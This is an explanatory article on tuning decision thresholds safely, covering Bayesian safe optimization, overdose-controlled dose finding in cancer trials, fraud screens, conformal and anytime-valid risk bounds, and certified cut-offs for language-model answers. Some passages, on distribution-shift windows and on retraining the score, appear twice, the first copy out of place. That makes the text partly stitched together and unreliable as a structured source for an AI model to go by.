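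Losalka and Scarlett prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial stays within the limit and any safe setting left out at the end has harm within ε of c. For common smooth kernels, ε shrinks towards zero as the number of trials grows. Unlike SafeOpt's bound, theirs doesn't depend on the number of candidate settings. Making the grid twice as fine roughly doubles the number of trials SafeOpt's bound allows for, even though the problem is the same.

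For fraud, the strictest setting, θ = 0, is certainly safe because the company approves nothing. But the company would learn nothing from a week there, so it would do better to start from its seed setting of 0.30. The assumption that loosening can only add harm fails if the company also limits the number of honest payments it refuses, since that number is highest at θ = 0 and falls as θ rises. The permitted range then has a minimum as well as a maximum, and if the limits on fraud and refusals are tight enough, no setting satisfies both.

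### Results in simulation

Losalka and Scarlett's simulated clinical trial uses this formula for toxicity, with dose rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and age from 0 to 2:

toxicity = 1 / (1 + exp(−5 × dose × age))

The limit is 0.9, which permits doses up to about 0.44 at age 1 and 0.22 at age 2. M-SafeUCB traced this boundary almost exactly and never chose an unsafe dose. The test was easy, though, because the algorithm observed the exact toxicity of each dose, whereas a real trial would observe only whether each patient had a severe reaction. The formula also gives a toxicity of 0.5 to patients who receive no drug, and no real trial would use a limit of 0.9.

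SafeOpt and a simpler method called PredVar, which always runs the most uncertain permitted setting, also stayed within the limit. All three methods mapped the safe region about equally well, but M-SafeUCB tended to run fewer trials far below the limit. SafeOpt came close to M-SafeUCB when it had a good estimate of L and did worse when the estimate was two to five times too low. On a task of swinging a pendulum upright, SafeOpt matched M-SafeUCB but needed much more computation. In these tests, the main benefits of using monotonicity were simplicity and speed.

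M-SafeUCB suits problems where the best setting is at the edge of the safe range. But a drug may work best at a moderate dose, and a payment company's profit may peak well before fraud reaches the limit. *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints* (Losalka and Scarlett, 2024) therefore introduces M-SafeOpt, which requires only the harm to be monotone. It loosens a setting only where doing so could still lead to a higher reward.

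To judge whether further loosening can only add harm, M-SafeOpt needs a minimum rate at which harm rises, as well as a maximum rate at which reward can rise. Suppose the lower bound on harm at θ = 0.46 is 1.4, and harm rises by at least 2 per unit of θ. Harm must then reach the limit of 2.0 by θ = 0.76, since 0.6 / 2 = 0.30, and no looser setting can be safe. If the highest plausible reward at 0.76 is below what the company can already get at another setting, the method stops expanding there. A company may struggle to supply the minimum rate, because fraud could stay flat over part of the range.

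In a simulated trial of two drugs, where efficacy peaked at intermediate doses, M-SafeOpt chose no unsafe doses and concentrated on good ones. PredVar and a version of SafeOpt with separate reward and safety functions also found good doses eventually, but kept sampling poor ones. M-SafeOpt did not map the whole safe region because it stopped exploring where there was nothing to gain.

### The same problem in cancer trials

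Cancer researchers faced this problem long before SafeOpt. A phase I trial is typically a drug's first test in people, and the patients usually have advanced cancer and no standard treatments left. Tighiouart and Rogatko (2010) explain in *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials* that the aim is to find the maximum tolerated dose, at which a chosen share of patients suffer a dose-limiting toxicity, meaning a medically unacceptable side effect. *A web tool for designing and conducting phase I trials* puts the usual target between 20% and 33%. Here θ is the dose, g is the probability of a dose-limiting toxicity, and c is the target. Most designs assume that toxicity rises with dose.

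O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher (1990), in *Continual reassessment method*, proposed fitting a simple model of toxicity to the results so far and concentrating the trial on the best current estimate of the target dose. They argued that the exact shape of the whole curve matters little, provided the model is about right near the target. In the usual version, the next patients receive the dose whose estimated toxicity is closest to the target:

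next dose = the dose d with the smallest |estimated toxicity at d − c|

Suppose the target is 30% and the estimates for two neighbouring doses are 22% and 35%. The method gives the next patients the higher dose, because 35% is closer to the target. Mozgunov and Jaki (2019), in *Improving safety of the continual reassessment method via a modified allocation rule*, object that it does not account for the uncertainty in the estimates or the ethical problem of giving many patients overly toxic doses.

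Escalation with overdose control, or EWOC, takes account of the uncertainty. Babb, Rogatko and Zacks (1998), in *Cancer phase I clinical trials*, designed it to approach the maximum tolerated dose as fast as possible while limiting the predicted share of patients who receive more than that dose. Each new patient gets the dose d that satisfies:

P(maximum tolerated dose < d, given the data so far) = α

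Because toxicity rises with dose, d is above the maximum tolerated dose exactly when g(d) is above c. EWOC therefore picks the dose at which the 1 − α upper confidence bound on toxicity equals c. This is essentially M-SafeUCB's rule for a single x, though EWOC was published 24 years earlier.

The two methods differ in how cautious they are. In a trial of the cancer drug ceritinib, described in *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* (2020), the next patient received the largest dose with less than a 25% chance that the risk of a dose-limiting toxicity exceeded 33%. That 25% limit, α, applies to each decision separately, whereas the δ of a safe-set method covers the whole series of trials. Tighiouart and Rogatko show that choosing α amounts to weighting overdoses against underdoses by a factor of (1 − α)/α, so at α = 0.25 an overdose counts three times as heavily as an underdose of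 the same size. Giving underdoses some weight is reasonable for patients who have run out of other treatments, since too low a dose may not help them.

In simulations, Babb and colleagues found that EWOC overdosed a smaller share of patients than a variant of the continual reassessment method, caused fewer toxic reactions and estimated the maximum tolerated dose about as accurately. EWOC also led to fewer overdoses in later simulations by other researchers, which Tighiouart and Rogatko summarize, but EWOC with a fixed α was generally slower to settle on the right dose.

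Many trials therefore start with a small α and raise it as evidence accumulates. In a trial of the drug R115777 that began in 1999, the first dose was 60 mg/m² and α rose from 0.3 to 0.5. After 33 patients, the recommended dose was 328 mg/m², with a 95% interval of 160.5 to 536.1 for the maximum tolerated dose. At α = 0.5, the next patient had an even chance of receiving too much. Wheeler (2016) also points out, in *Incoherent dose-escalation in phase I trials using the escalation with overdose control*, that if α rises regardless of patients' outcomes, the method can recommend a higher dose immediately after a toxic reaction. A payment company that lowered β on a fixed schedule could also loosen its screen straight after a bad week.

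Using a completed trial of naptumonab estafenatox, Tighiouart and Rogatko also found that leaving out a relevant x, in this case an important predictor of toxicity, leads to severe side effects in a high percentage of patients, while a significant proportion receive too little of the drug. Similarly, a single θ for all merchants could be too loose for gift cards and too strict for groceries.

Wheeler, Mander and colleagues, in *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method*, note that most phase I trials use the older 3 + 3 design, which follows fixed rules and finds the maximum tolerated dose less accurately than newer statistical methods. In June 2012, the US Food and Drug Administration rejected a proposal to use EWOC and required a variation of the older design instead. Rogatko, Cook-Wiens and colleagues (2015), in *Escalation with Overdose Control is More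 Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration*, responded with simulations in which the required design did worse than three versions of EWOC. Rogatko helped to invent EWOC, so an independent comparison would carry more weight.

### When a stricter setting does more harm

Monotonicity depends on what the company counts as harm. Suppose it stops blocking payments that score θ or higher and sends them to reviewers instead. Reviews delay customers, so the company requires that no more than 25% of flagged payments turn out to be honest. These invented figures show what happens as it raises θ and flags fewer payments:

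| θ | Payments flagged | Honest payments among them | Share honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 400 | 90 | 22.5% |
| 0.70 | 200 | 70 | 35% |
| 0.80 | 100 | 10 | 10% |

As θ rises, the number of honest payments flagged falls at each step, but their share of all flagged payments rises and then falls. Thresholds of 0.60 and 0.80 meet the limit, but 0.70 does not. The share rises at 0.70 because the 200 payments that score between 0.60 and 0.70 are no longer flagged, and 180 of them are fraudulent. If the chance of fraud always rose with the score, the honest share of flagged payments would never rise with θ. But scores can rank payments badly, for example during a kind of attack that is new to the model.

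Fraud per 100 approved payments has the same weakness. Suppose the company approves 40,000 payments, of which 600 are fraudulent, for a rate of 1.50. If a looser θ adds 5,000 payments, 25 of them fraudulent, the rate falls to 1.39 even though more fraud has gone through. The harm function g avoids this because it counts frauds per 100 payments received, and the number received doesn't depend on which payments the screen approves.

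Even a count of missed frauds can fail to be monotone when people have to act on the alarms. Suppose that each week 800 frauds arrive and reviewers can check 1,000 payments, which they take in order of arrival. They catch every fraud they check, and payments they don't reach go through.

| θ | Payments flagged | Frauds among them | Frauds caught | Frauds missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 400 | 300 | 300 | 500 |
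| 0.80 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 300 |
| 0.70 | 2,000 | 620 | 310 | 490 |
| 0.60 | 4,000 | 700 | 175 | 625 |

At 0.60 the reviewers reach only a quarter of the flagged payments, so they catch only a quarter of the frauds among them. With a limit of 400 missed frauds a week, 0.80 is the only safe setting in the table. If the company certified 0.80 and assumed every stricter setting was safe too, it might lower θ to 0.60 as a precaution and miss more than twice as many frauds.

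Reviewing the highest scores first would solve the problem in this example. The reviewers would check the same 1,000 payments at 0.60 as at 0.80 and miss the same 300 frauds. If the company can't arrange this, it should require each stricter setting to pass on its own upper bound. It would then move from 0.80 towards 0.60 in small steps, as carefully as when loosening the screen.

A change in what the unfamiliar cases look like affects g, but a change in the familiar cases or in how many unfamiliar cases arrive does not. In the simulation, unfamiliar scores had a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 4 for the first 50,000 cases, and then the mean moved to −5. At the setting where the harm had been exactly 5%, this shift raised it to about 8%. An estimate based on the whole history is slow to reflect the change, because the old cases far outnumber the new ones.

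Their remedy is to use only a window of the most recent unfamiliar cases. A short window picks up the change sooner, but it contains fewer cases, so the margin is wider and θ has to stay stricter. The method raises an alarm when even the lower bound on harm is above the limit:

ĝ_t(θ_{t−1}) − ψ_t > c

In one version, the alarm empties the window and sends every case back to a human. This ends the violation immediately, and the method then loosens θ again from the start. A window of 10,000 cases worked well. With a window of 5,000, the alarm came earlier, but θ never got close to its best value. In a second test, the unfamiliar images changed from digits, house numbers and textures to ordinary photographs, which are harder to tell from the familiar ones. In both tests, the harm exceeded the limit for a while after the change, and the theorem does not cover that period.

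### Improving the score as well

No choice of θ separates familiar from unfamiliar cases well if their scores are similar. Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *ASAT*, therefore use the human labels to improve the score too. Each time enough new unfamiliar cases arrive, their method trains a small neural network to score familiar cases high and unfamiliar ones low. Training also produces a threshold, but the method discards it because it may break the limit, and calculates a new one from an upper bound as before. The new score replaces the old one only if it lets through clearly more familiar cases.

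The harm estimate now divides by the total weight of the labelled unfamiliar cases:

ĝ_t(θ) = (total weight of those scoring above θ) / (total weight of them all)

A case that the doctor would have seen anyway has weight 1, and a case from a random check has weight 1/p. This removes the need to count cases that nobody checked.

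## Certifying a threshold from labelled decisions

The payment company can also certify a setting by counting, with no Gaussian process and no Lipschitz constant. It needs a random sample of payments whose true outcomes it knows, whatever their scores. Suppose it has 10,000 of them. A fraud that scored 0.33 would get through at every θ above 0.33 and at no other, so each labelled payment is evidence about all the candidate settings at once. The estimated harm is:

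ĝ(θ) = 100 × (frauds in the sample that score below θ) / 10,000

Another sample would give slightly different counts, so the company adds a margin for chance and compares the resulting upper bound with its limit of 2.0. Here are some invented counts with their 95% upper bounds:

| θ | Frauds scoring below θ | Estimated harm | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 120 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| 0.34 | 145 | 1.45 | 1.66 |
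| 0.38 | 170 | 1.70 | 1.93 |
| 0.42 | 185 | 1.85 | 2.09 |
| 0.46 | 195 | 1.95 | 2.19 |

The company deploys 0.38, the loosest setting whose upper bound is within the limit. The estimate at 0.46 is also below 2.0, but the sample is too small to rule out chance.

### High probability or on average

Each of these bounds has a 5% chance of being too low, and a company that picks the loosest setting to pass will tend to pick one that passed by luck. To address this, Learn then Test, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues published in 2022, tests the hypothesis that each setting breaks the limit and certifies the setting only if the data reject that hypothesis. One way to allow for many tests is to divide δ among them. With 71 candidates, each test has a failure probability of 0.0007, the margin roughly doubles, and the loosest setting in the table to pass is 0.34.

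If harm can only rise with θ, the company can do better by testing from the strictest setting upwards and stopping at the first failure. To certify any unsafe setting, it would first have to certify the strictest unsafe one by mistake, and the chance of that is at most δ. Each test can therefore use the whole of δ, and 0.38 passes. Both versions give a guarantee that holds with high probability, where θ̂ is the setting that the company picks from the data:

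P(g(θ̂) ≤ c) ≥ 1 − δ

Conformal risk control, which an overlapping group of researchers published in 2024, gives a guarantee that holds on average. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, explain that it picks the most permissive setting at which a slightly raised estimate of harm meets the limit. It also needs harm to be monotone. The adjustment treats the next payment, whose outcome nobody knows yet, as a fraud that gets through:

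100 × (frauds scoring below θ + 1) / (10,000 + 1) ≤ c

At 0.46 the left side is 1.96, so this method would choose 0.46. Its guarantee is:

E[g(θ̂)] ≤ c

The average is taken over all the samples the company might have drawn. If 1,000 companies used this method, their average harm would be within the limit, but with closely spaced candidate thresholds nearly half of them would slightly exceed it. A company that wants every trial to stay within the limit needs the high-probability version.

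### Looking at the data every week

Both guarantees apply to a single sample whose size the company fixed in advance. But a live system keeps producing labels, and the company will want to check each week whether it can loosen θ. Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024) point out in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* that guarantees for one batch do not carry over to a stream.

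If a setting's harm is just above the limit, each new sample has about a 5% chance of certifying it by mistake. If the company draws a sample every week and loosens θ as soon as one passes, the chance of a mistake within 20 weeks is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Pooling the samples delays the mistake but does not prevent it. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the running average will eventually stray further from the true value than any fixed multiple of its standard error.

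An anytime-valid bound holds at every moment of the stream at once:

P(g(θ_t) ≤ c for every t) ≥ 1 − δ

Xu and colleagues obtain one from imaginary bets. For each candidate θ, a gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the setting is safe. Writing harm as a share of cases, so that c = 0.02, each labelled case i changes the gambler's wealth W as follows:

W_i(θ) = W_{i−1}(θ) × (1 + b_i × (c − h_i(θ)))

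Here h_i(θ) is 1 if the case would do harm at θ and 0 otherwise. The gambler chooses the bet size b_i before seeing the outcome. With b = 0.4, a harmless payment raises the wealth by 0.8% and a fraud cuts it by 39%. If the true harm is at or above the limit, the odds never favour the gambler, so the expected wealth cannot grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. With δ = 0.05, the company can therefore certify a setting when that setting's wealth reaches 20, however often the company has checked.

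The number of labelled payments needed to certify a threshold depends on how far the harm is below the limit. At 1.2 frauds per 100 payments, certification takes about 1,600 labelled payments on average. At 1.9, it takes about 115,000 even with the best possible bets. Halving the gap between the harm and the limit makes certification take about four times as many cases, and Khosravi and Huo (2026) prove in *Conformal Selective Acting* that no sequential test can avoid this.

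### Starting with a human on every case

*Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) uses an anytime-valid bound to tune a threshold from the first day of deployment. In its example, a classifier labels brain scans as normal or Alzheimer's disease. A scan from a patient with another disease belongs to neither class, but the classifier may still assign it to one with high confidence.

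A separate score measures how familiar each scan looks. The classifier decides the scans that score above θ and a doctor examines the rest, so in this system a lower θ is looser. The harm is the share of unfamiliar scans that the classifier decides:

g(θ) = P(score > θ, given that the scan is unfamiliar)

Before deployment, developers have many familiar scans but few unfamiliar ones, so they often choose the θ that lets through 95% of the familiar ones. Vishwakarma and colleagues report that, on a standard benchmark, this can also let through 60% to 96% of unfamiliar cases, whereas their own limit is 5%.

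Their method starts with θ_0 = ∞, so a doctor examines every scan. Any scan at or below the current θ goes to the doctor, who labels it as familiar or unfamiliar. A scan above θ goes to the doctor only with probability p, and otherwise the classifier's answer stands. After each case, the method recalculates the harm of every candidate threshold and moves to the loosest one whose upper bound on harm is within the limit.

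The random checks keep the labels from being selective. Suppose 50 of 1,000 unfamiliar scans scored above the current θ, so the true harm is 5%. Without checks, the doctor sees only the other 950, and the hospital estimates that the harm is zero. Its estimates for looser settings are also too low, because they omit the same 50 scans. With p = 0.2, the doctor sees about 10 of the 50. Counting each once would give an estimate of 10/960, or 1.0%. Each one represents five scans, so the method weights it by 1/p = 5, which brings the count back to 50.

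With N_t as the number of unfamiliar cases so far, the estimator is:

ĝ_t(θ) = (1/N_t) × Σ Z_u(θ)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar cases. Z_u(θ) is 0 for a case u that scored at or below θ. For a case that scored above θ, it depends on what happened when the case arrived:

- Z_u(θ) = 1 if the score was at or below the θ in force, so that the case went to the doctor as a matter of course;
- Z_u(θ) = 1/p if the doctor saw the case in a random check;
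- Z_u(θ) = 0 if nobody checked it.

Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average. In their proof, N_t includes every unfamiliar case, even those that nobody checked, which a hospital cannot count. A hospital that divided by the 960 cases it knows about would get 5.2% instead of 5.0%, an error on the safe side.

The margin, with natural logarithms, is:

ψ_t = √( (3v_t / N_t) × [2 log log(3v_t N_t / 2) + log(2m/δ)] )

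Here m is the number of candidate settings, and v_t = 1 − r_t + r_t/p², where r_t is the share of unfamiliar cases that came from random checks. The new threshold is the lowest θ for which ĝ_t(θ) + ψ_t ≤ c.

The 1/p² term makes v_t larger when checks are less frequent. In the example, v_t is about 1.25 with p = 0.2 and about 6.3 with p = 0.01. Cutting the checks to one in a hundred would save the doctor a lot of work, but the hospital would need about five times as many unfamiliar cases to get the same margin.

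### The theorem and the tests

The theorem assumes that cases arrive independently from a mix that never changes, and that extreme scores are rare. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the harm stays within the limit at every moment after a warm-up period. The warm-up ends when v_t × N_t reaches 173 × log(8/δ), which is about 880 unfamiliar cases if δ = 0.05 and doctors have examined every scan. The theorem does not cover the warm-up itself, but this is not a danger with the proved margin, because with 100 candidates and a limit of 5% the hospital would need about 15,500 unfamiliar cases before it could loosen θ at all.

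The theorem also bounds the number of cases before the first loosening. This number grows roughly in proportion to 1/(γc²), where γ is the share of unfamiliar cases, so halving the limit c makes the wait about four times as long.

For their experiments, Vishwakarma and colleagues used a smaller margin of the same form, with constants that they tuned on simulated coin flips. They set both δ and p to 0.2. These are their averages over ten runs with simulated scores:

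| Share of cases that are unfamiliar | Cases before the first loosening | Cases until harm stays within 2.5 points of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 37,534 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 32,473 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 17,312 |
| 20% | 1,770 | 6,500 |

When one case in five is unfamiliar, the tuned margin allows the first loosening after 1,770 cases, whereas the proved margin with 100 candidates would need about 70,000. Only about 350 of those 1,770 cases are unfamiliar, but the theorem's warm-up at δ = 0.2 requires about 640 unfamiliar cases. The experiments therefore support a faster method than the one the theorem covers.

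The method with the tuned margin kept harm within 5% on simulated scores and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, as long as conditions stayed the same. The usual fixed threshold far exceeded that limit throughout, and a version that adapted θ without the margin also exceeded it.

The same study also tested changing conditions. Changes in the familiar cases, or in how many unfamiliar cases arrive, do not affect g, but changes in what the unfamiliar cases look like do. In the simulation, unfamiliar scores had a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 4 for the first 50,000 cases, and then the mean moved to −5. At the setting where the harm had been exactly 5%, the shift raised it to about 8%. An estimate based on the whole history is slow to reflect the change because the old cases far outnumber the new ones.

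Their remedy is to use only a window of the most recent unfamiliar cases. A short window picks up the change sooner, but it contains fewer cases, so the margin is wider and θ has to stay stricter. The method raises an alarm when even the lower bound on harm is above the limit:

ĝ_t(θ_{t−1}) − ψ_t > c

In one version, the alarm empties the window and sends every case back to a human. This ends the violation immediately, and the method then loosens θ again from the start. A window of 10,000 cases worked well, while one of 5,000 gave an earlier alarm but kept θ from ever getting close to its best value. In a second test, the unfamiliar images changed from digits, house numbers and textures to ordinary photographs, which are harder to tell from the familiar ones. In both tests, the harm exceeded the limit for a while after the change, a period the theorem does not cover.

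### Improving the score as well

No threshold θ separates familiar from unfamiliar cases well if their scores are similar. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) therefore uses the human labels to improve the score too. Each time enough new unfamiliar cases have come in, it trains a small neural network to score familiar cases high and unfamiliar ones low. Training also produces a threshold, but that threshold may break the limit, so the method discards it and calculates a new one from an upper bound as before. It adopts the new score only if that score lets through clearly more familiar cases than the old one.

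The harm estimate now divides by the total weight of the labelled unfamiliar cases:

ĝ_t(θ) = (total weight of those scoring above θ) / (total weight of them all)

A case that the doctor saw as a matter of course has weight 1, and one from a random check has weight 1/p. With these weights, we don't need to count cases that nobody checked.

A retrained score will usually look better on its own training cases than on new ones. The theorem by Yamada and colleagues therefore applies to a version of the method that estimates harm only from cases that arrived after the latest training. Their experiments used another version that reuses all the cases, adopts a new score immediately and has a tuned margin.

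In tests on CIFAR-10 with unchanging conditions, ASAT kept the harm below 5%. It improved the share of familiar cases let through by over 40% compared with a method that adapted only the threshold, when both started from the same score. It did worse at first because its margin is wider and it had to wait for more unfamiliar cases. After a shift to a different set of unfamiliar images, ASAT also exceeded the limit by more than the threshold-only method did, because its score had become specialized to the old images, but it recovered quickly. Both methods assume that the human labels are correct, a strong assumption for rare diseases.

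### What random checks cost

In the hospital, a random check takes some of a doctor's time and may delay a diagnosis. At the payment company, it can cost someone money, because checking a blocked payment means letting it through.

Suppose the company blocks 5,000 payments a week, 2,000 of them fraudulent. If it approves a random 5% of the blocked payments as a check, it lets through about 100 extra frauds, or 0.2 per 100 payments received. That would raise a setting's harm from 1.9 to 2.1, above the limit, so the company has to count the harm from these checks as part of the trial's harm.

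The company can reduce this harm by checking only payments that score just above θ. In the earlier example, g(0.30) was 1.2 and 1,500 payments a week scored between 0.30 and 0.35. Suppose the company approves a random 5% of these for two weeks, and 24 of the 150 turn out to be fraudulent. With 97.5% confidence, the fraud rate in this group is at most about 23%, so moving to 0.35 would add at most 0.69 to the harm. Adding this to the upper bound at 0.30, which is about 1.27, gives about 1.96. The company can therefore certify 0.35 after letting through 24 frauds in the test. A full week at 0.35 would have let through about 240 more frauds than a week at 0.30.

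This calculation assumes that fraudsters will not send more of these payments once the company approves them all, but it needs no assumption about how quickly harm changes with θ.

Xu and colleagues work out which cases are most worth labelling under a fixed budget. Their rule makes the chance of labelling a case proportional to the standard deviation of its harm, given the information available about it, so it most often labels the cases whose harm is hardest to predict. It weights each label by one over the probability of labelling that case. The system's predictions can also reduce the noise in the estimate. Poor predictions slow certification but do not invalidate the guarantee.

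They tested the rule with labelling limited to 30% of cases, on simulated data and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For the same number of labels, it got closer to the best safe setting than random labelling or labelling everything did, and it broke the limit in fewer than 5% of runs. But the rule treats all labels as equally expensive. For the payment company, a label on a payment with even odds of fraud costs much more than one on a payment that is almost certainly honest.

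### Learning about a new policy from a safe one

Weighting by 1/p is a special case of a more general technique. A policy gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. If the company has data from a safe policy π_0, it can estimate the harm of another policy π without running it, by giving each past decision the weight:

w = π(action | case) / π_0(action | case)

If π_0 approves 5% of payments that score 0.33 and π approves all of them, each recorded approval of such a payment has a weight of 20. If π_0 approves none of them, as with an ordinary threshold below 0.33, computing the weight would require dividing by zero.

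Prinster and colleagues use these weights to decide how far a new policy may move from a safe one. They cap the ratio of the two policies' probabilities. A cap near zero gives the safe policy, and a very high cap gives the new one. With a cap of 4, for example, a company that now approves 5% of payments at 0.33 could approve at most 20% of them. The method starts with a low cap and raises it, then picks the highest cap for which the adjusted estimate of harm is within the limit at that cap and at every lower one. It then draws actions from the new policy and rejects some at random to stay within the cap.

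Unlike ordinary conformal risk control, this method works even when harm is not monotone. The guarantee still holds only on average, so a single deployment could exceed the limit. It also requires that the new policy face the same kinds of cases as the safe policy did, and that those cases respond to each action in the same way.

Prinster and colleagues tested the method on medical questions, on choosing which data to label, and on designing biological molecules. In molecule design, a moderate limit on risk could improve the results because the system made fewer attempts at infeasible designs. A fraud screen would benefit in this way only if its riskiest trials were also the least useful.

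### When a test is always available

Sometimes the operator can pay for a test that reveals the truth about any case. Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled*, study a hospital that screens patients one at a time, either testing each patient or predicting from symptoms whether the patient is ill. Their method, SCOUT, tests patients whose risk score is in an uncertain middle band and predicts the rest. The band starts wide and narrows as the estimates improve.

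With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of patients the hospital gets wrong stays within the limit after every patient. SCOUT needs more tests than a hospital that already knew the risks would, but the excess grows only roughly with the square root of the number of patients, so a hundred times as many patients would mean about ten times as many extra tests. The proof assumes a logistic model, in which the risk is a fixed S-shaped function of a weighted sum of the patient's features. Baharav and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data, where the error rate rose towards the limit without crossing it.

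The error limit applies to all patients, including those the hospital tests, for whom it makes no mistakes. If the hospital tests 60% of patients and the limit is 5%, up to 12.5% of its predictions for the others could be wrong. The same problem arises when a system releases only some of its answers, so Khosravi and Huo count errors only among the answers released.

### Thresholds for language models

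Many products based on language models have a safety classifier that scores each reply for harmful content. If the score is above a cut-off, the product sends a standard response instead. Xu and colleagues suggest that the operator could label replies from real conversations and use an anytime-valid bound to set the cut-off, although they did not test this. Labels are easier to get here than for payments, because a reviewer can read a withheld reply without sending it to the user.

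Khosravi and Huo tested their method, Conformal Selective Acting, on language models. In their example, a hospital's assistant answers clinical questions, and a rule-based checker marks each answer as passing or failing. The hospital's contract allows at most 5% of the released answers to fail. The assistant generates five answers to each question, and the score measures how much they disagree. The system releases an answer only when this score is at or below θ.

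The method runs a separate series of bets for each of 15 candidate thresholds, and a candidate's wealth changes only when that threshold would have released the answer. The system uses the loosest certified threshold and releases nothing if no threshold has passed. The guarantee holds throughout the stream, but it allows slack above the limit. This slack shrinks with the square root of the number of released answers. Khosravi and Huo put it at 1.2 to 3.0 percentage points in their main tests, which is a lot if the limit is 5%.

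In 480 simulated streams from eight sets of questions, the failure rate never crossed the limit. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the model failed on 31.5% of questions. With a limit of 20%, the method released 39.4% of the answers, and 11.4% of those failed. Conformal risk control released nothing on six of the eight sets. This comparison used a limit of 20% for every medical set, so it is weak evidence for a hospital that can tolerate only a 5% failure rate.

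The method also stayed within the limit in 100 runs on models that kept training between rounds, and released at least half of the answers. In 16 tests with the questions in deliberately awkward orders, it never broke the limit, but in nine of them it released no answers, although the paper's abstract claims that it never refuses entirely. If the checker can finish before an answer goes out, the hospital could hold back every answer that fails. A certified threshold is more useful when the check is slow, or when the hospital can check only a sample.

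Very low limits require many labels. To certify with δ = 0.05 that at most 1 in 10,000 replies is harmful, an operator would need about 30,000 labelled replies, none of them harmful.

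## What the safety guarantee promises and what it assumes

Most of the methods so far come with a theorem saying that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe. A company that relies on such a theorem needs to know what counts as safe, what the probability refers to, and what has to be true beforehand. Many later theorems follow the one that Sui and colleagues proved for SafeOpt. In terms of a harm limit, with separate functions for harm and reward, it becomes:

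P( g(θ_t) ≤ c for every t ≥ 1, and r(θ̂_t) ≥ r*_ε − ε for every t ≥ t* ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here θ̂_t is the setting the company would choose after round t, r*_ε is the highest reward in the reachable set, and t* is a number of trials given by the theorem.

The first half of the guarantee covers every trial, with no warm-up period. The second half is that, after t* trials, the chosen setting is within ε of the best reachable one. Both halves hold jointly in the same run, so the company doesn't have to add two failure probabilities.

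To make all the confidence intervals hold at once, Sui and colleagues use a large multiplier:

β_t = √( 2B² + 300 × γ_t × log³(t/δ) )

B is the RKHS norm bound, an assumed limit on how complex the harm function is. γ_t is the most information that t trials could give about the function. In the payment example, with B = 3 and δ = 0.05, the multiplier after one week is about 155, compared with 2 in the earlier table.

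A large multiplier also makes t* large. It is the smallest t for which:

t / (β_t² × γ_t) ≥ 8 × (N + 1) / (ε² × log(1 + 1/σ²))

N is the number of reachable settings, here 30, and σ is the noise in a weekly result, about 0.05. With ε = 0.10, the company would need at least 300 million weekly trials for the guarantee to apply. SafeOpt found good settings within 100 trials in simulation, so this worst-case bound is very loose. The second half of the theorem shows that the method eventually succeeds, but it is useless for planning how many trials to run.

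### What δ covers

The failure probability δ applies to a whole tuning run. With δ = 0.05, there is at most a 5% chance that the run contains any breach, whether the run lasts five weeks or 500. The theorem does not bound the number or size of breaches in a run that has them. The company might exceed the limit once by 0.01, or exceed it by a wide margin every week.

Suppose the company tunes separate thresholds for 40 merchants, each with δ = 0.05. On average, up to two of the 40 runs may contain a breach. If the runs are independent and each has a 5% chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. To keep this overall chance at or below 5%, the company can set δ to 0.05 / 40 = 0.00125 in each run.

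Experimenters often report the violation rate instead, which is the share of trials that break the harm limit. A violation rate of 0.1% is not necessarily safer than δ = 0.05, because in runs of 200 trials it means one breach for every five runs on average.

The probability in the theorem comes from noise in the data, while the harm function is fixed and unknown. If the assumptions hold, the 5% applies to this company's harm function. A guarantee that averaged over many possible harm functions would be weaker, because the method could always be safe for 95% of them and always fail for the rest.

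### Expected harm and extreme harm

The harm function g is an average, so a single week can exceed the limit even at a safe setting. At g = 1.9, which is within the limit, the company expects 950 frauds a week, with a standard deviation of about 30. Roughly one week in 20 would have more than 1,000 frauds.

Rare, severe losses are a bigger problem. Suppose the company tunes several parameters and measures harm in money. Setting A loses $50,000 every week. Setting B usually loses $30,000, but each week there is a 1% chance that organized fraudsters exploit it and take another $2 million. The expected loss is $50,000 a week in both cases. If the company runs B for ten weeks, there is a 90% chance that no attack occurs, in which case B will look 40% cheaper than A.

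SafeOpt's theorem assumes that the noise never exceeds a known size. To meet that assumption at setting B, the company would have to allow for errors of about $2 million, which would make its intervals too wide to certify anything. It could instead define harm as the chance of losing more than $1 million in a week and limit that chance to 0.1%. But certifying this by counting alone, with δ = 0.05, would take about 3,000 weeks without such a loss.

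Some losses, such as a patient's death or a bankruptcy, are irreparable. Bandit algorithms, which learn by repeatedly choosing among options and observing the results, usually assume that losses are bounded, so that a bad choice early on matters little in the long run. If losses are unbounded, one trial can do more damage than all later successes can offset.

The system can limit this danger if it can abstain, which means declining to act on a case and accepting a known, tolerable loss. A cautious system acts only on cases similar to those where acting has gone well, and it abstains on the rest. This approach still requires an assumption about how fast the possible loss grows as cases become less similar.

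For payments, capping the amount makes this simpler. Suppose the company raises θ to 0.35 but still declines any payment above $200 that scores over 0.30. At most 1,500 payments a week fall in the new range, so the company can lose at most $300,000 a week on them, even if all are fraudulent. This limit doesn't depend on any probability, but the company learns nothing about the large payments it always declines. In medicine, abstaining may itself be dangerous, because an untreated patient can die.

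### Why some assumption is unavoidable

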